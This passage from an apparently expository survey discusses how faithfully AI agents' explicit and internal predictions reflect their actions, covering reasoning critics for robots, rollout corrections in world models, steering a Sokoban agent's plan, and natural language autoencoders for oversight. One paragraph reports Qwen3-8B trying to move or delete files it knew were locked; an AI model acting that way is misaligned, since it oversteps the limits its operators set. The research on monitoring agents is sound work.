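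Training affects faithfulness, so developers may be able to improve it. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to score whether a robot's reasoning fits what it sees and whether each step follows from the last, then rewarded the robot for high scores. They report that this made the robot more responsive to rare changes in a scene than a leading policy. But text can be accurate and coherent without affecting the action, so developers still need the replacement test even when the critic gives a high score.

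### Correcting a prediction from the inside

An operator who spots a mistake in a predicted future may want to correct it, but correcting one frame won't help much if the rollout goes wrong again in the next. In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how long corrections last in three world models, DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM, on three tasks each. They changed a model's internal activity during one prediction, then let it predict eight more steps without further changes.

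The reference correction replaced the model's activity with the activity it would have had if it had seen the real next observation. In one example from a platform game, this raised STORM's accuracy in predicting the terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 61.3% without the correction, so about a third of the improvement remained. The correction improved later predictions in all nine combinations of model and task, but the benefit shrank over time in five.

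Nobody can use this correction in practice, because it requires an observation the agent doesn't have yet. Yao and colleagues therefore tested ten methods that learn corrections from earlier examples. The best method did worse than the reference in eight of the nine combinations. Many had almost no effect, and some made the later predictions worse.

The researchers also traced where a correction is stored. In DIAMOND, which predicts images, it persisted mainly through the newest image, while in DreamerV3 it persisted through the memory h. Restoring DreamerV3's latent state z to its original value a step later left most of the effect in place, but restoring h removed it. A correction to what a person sees in a DreamerV3 prediction may therefore fade unless it also reaches the memory. The experiments measured only predictions, so they don't show whether a lasting correction would change what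 an agent does.

### Plans inside a network without a world model

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues show that an agent can have readable predictions that guide its actions even if its designers never gave it a world model. They studied a network that had learned to play Sokoban by trial and error. It was designed without a separate part for predicting what its moves will do, so it looks like a reactive policy.

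For each square of the board, the researchers trained simple probes on the network's internal activity. One set predicted whether the agent would later step onto the square and from which direction, and another predicted whether it would push a box off the square and which way. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five turns before its first move, which suggests that it was still working on its plan.

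Bush and colleagues then changed the plan. If g is the activity for a square and w is the direction in it that represents, for example, "push right", they set

g′ = g + w.

They used levels with a short route and a longer one. The agent normally takes the short one, so they marked its squares as "never" and the start of the longer route with the direction to take. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the longer route, compared with changes based on untrained probes:

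| Layer changed | Agent's own path | Agent's path, untrained probes | Route of a box | Route of a box, untrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Unlike the tests on generated video, this replacement test has a plausible alternative and a specific expected result. The box routes are also predictions about the environment, not just lists of moves. Although nobody designed the network to be readable, it meets all three conditions once researchers have decoded its plan.

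The agent's planning was easier to interpret in Sokoban than it would be elsewhere, because the researchers could guess which concepts the agent would need and the network's activity was laid out in a grid that matched the board. They write that it is still unknown whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan this way in an ordinary environment.

### Explicit predictions or internal activity

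An operator can inspect an explicit prediction, such as a video or a sentence, before the agent acts, without special training and without deciding in advance what to look for. Internal activity is harder to inspect because it consists of long lists of numbers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the tools for interpreting it also produce complicated results.

That difference is narrowing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to translate internal activity into text and another to turn the text back into activity. If the second model can reconstruct the original activity, the text must carry information about it. But this doesn't guarantee that every sentence is true or that the agent uses the information when it acts.

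A network can contain information that doesn't affect its actions. Arghal and colleagues decoded maps from a language model, but there was little evidence that the model used them. Mouseli and Moayedi found a clearer case. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-8B could identify almost perfectly whether a file was locked, provided the lock hadn't changed since the agent last saw its value. Yet 106 of its 112 violations involving log files were attempts to move or delete files that it had last seen listed as locked and that were still locked.

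Researchers who read an agent's internal activity therefore still need a replacement test. The main advantage of reading internal activity is that it can reveal a decision that the agent's text or video leaves out, as in the work of Esakkiraja and colleagues. It also works on agents that produce no explicit prediction.

When predictions are explicit, designers can also build the agent so that its actions depend on them. UniPi comes close to this, because its second network works out the movements from the generated frames. If that network received nothing else, a video of the cup passing to the right of the glass would lead to different movements from a video of it passing to the left, unless the network had learned to ignore its input. In most newer robots, the action network also receives the current camera image, which helps the robot react but lets it bypass the prediction. Even if a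 robot had to follow its video, the video would show only what the robot was going to do. To learn why it predicted that route, researchers would still have to look inside the video model or change its input.
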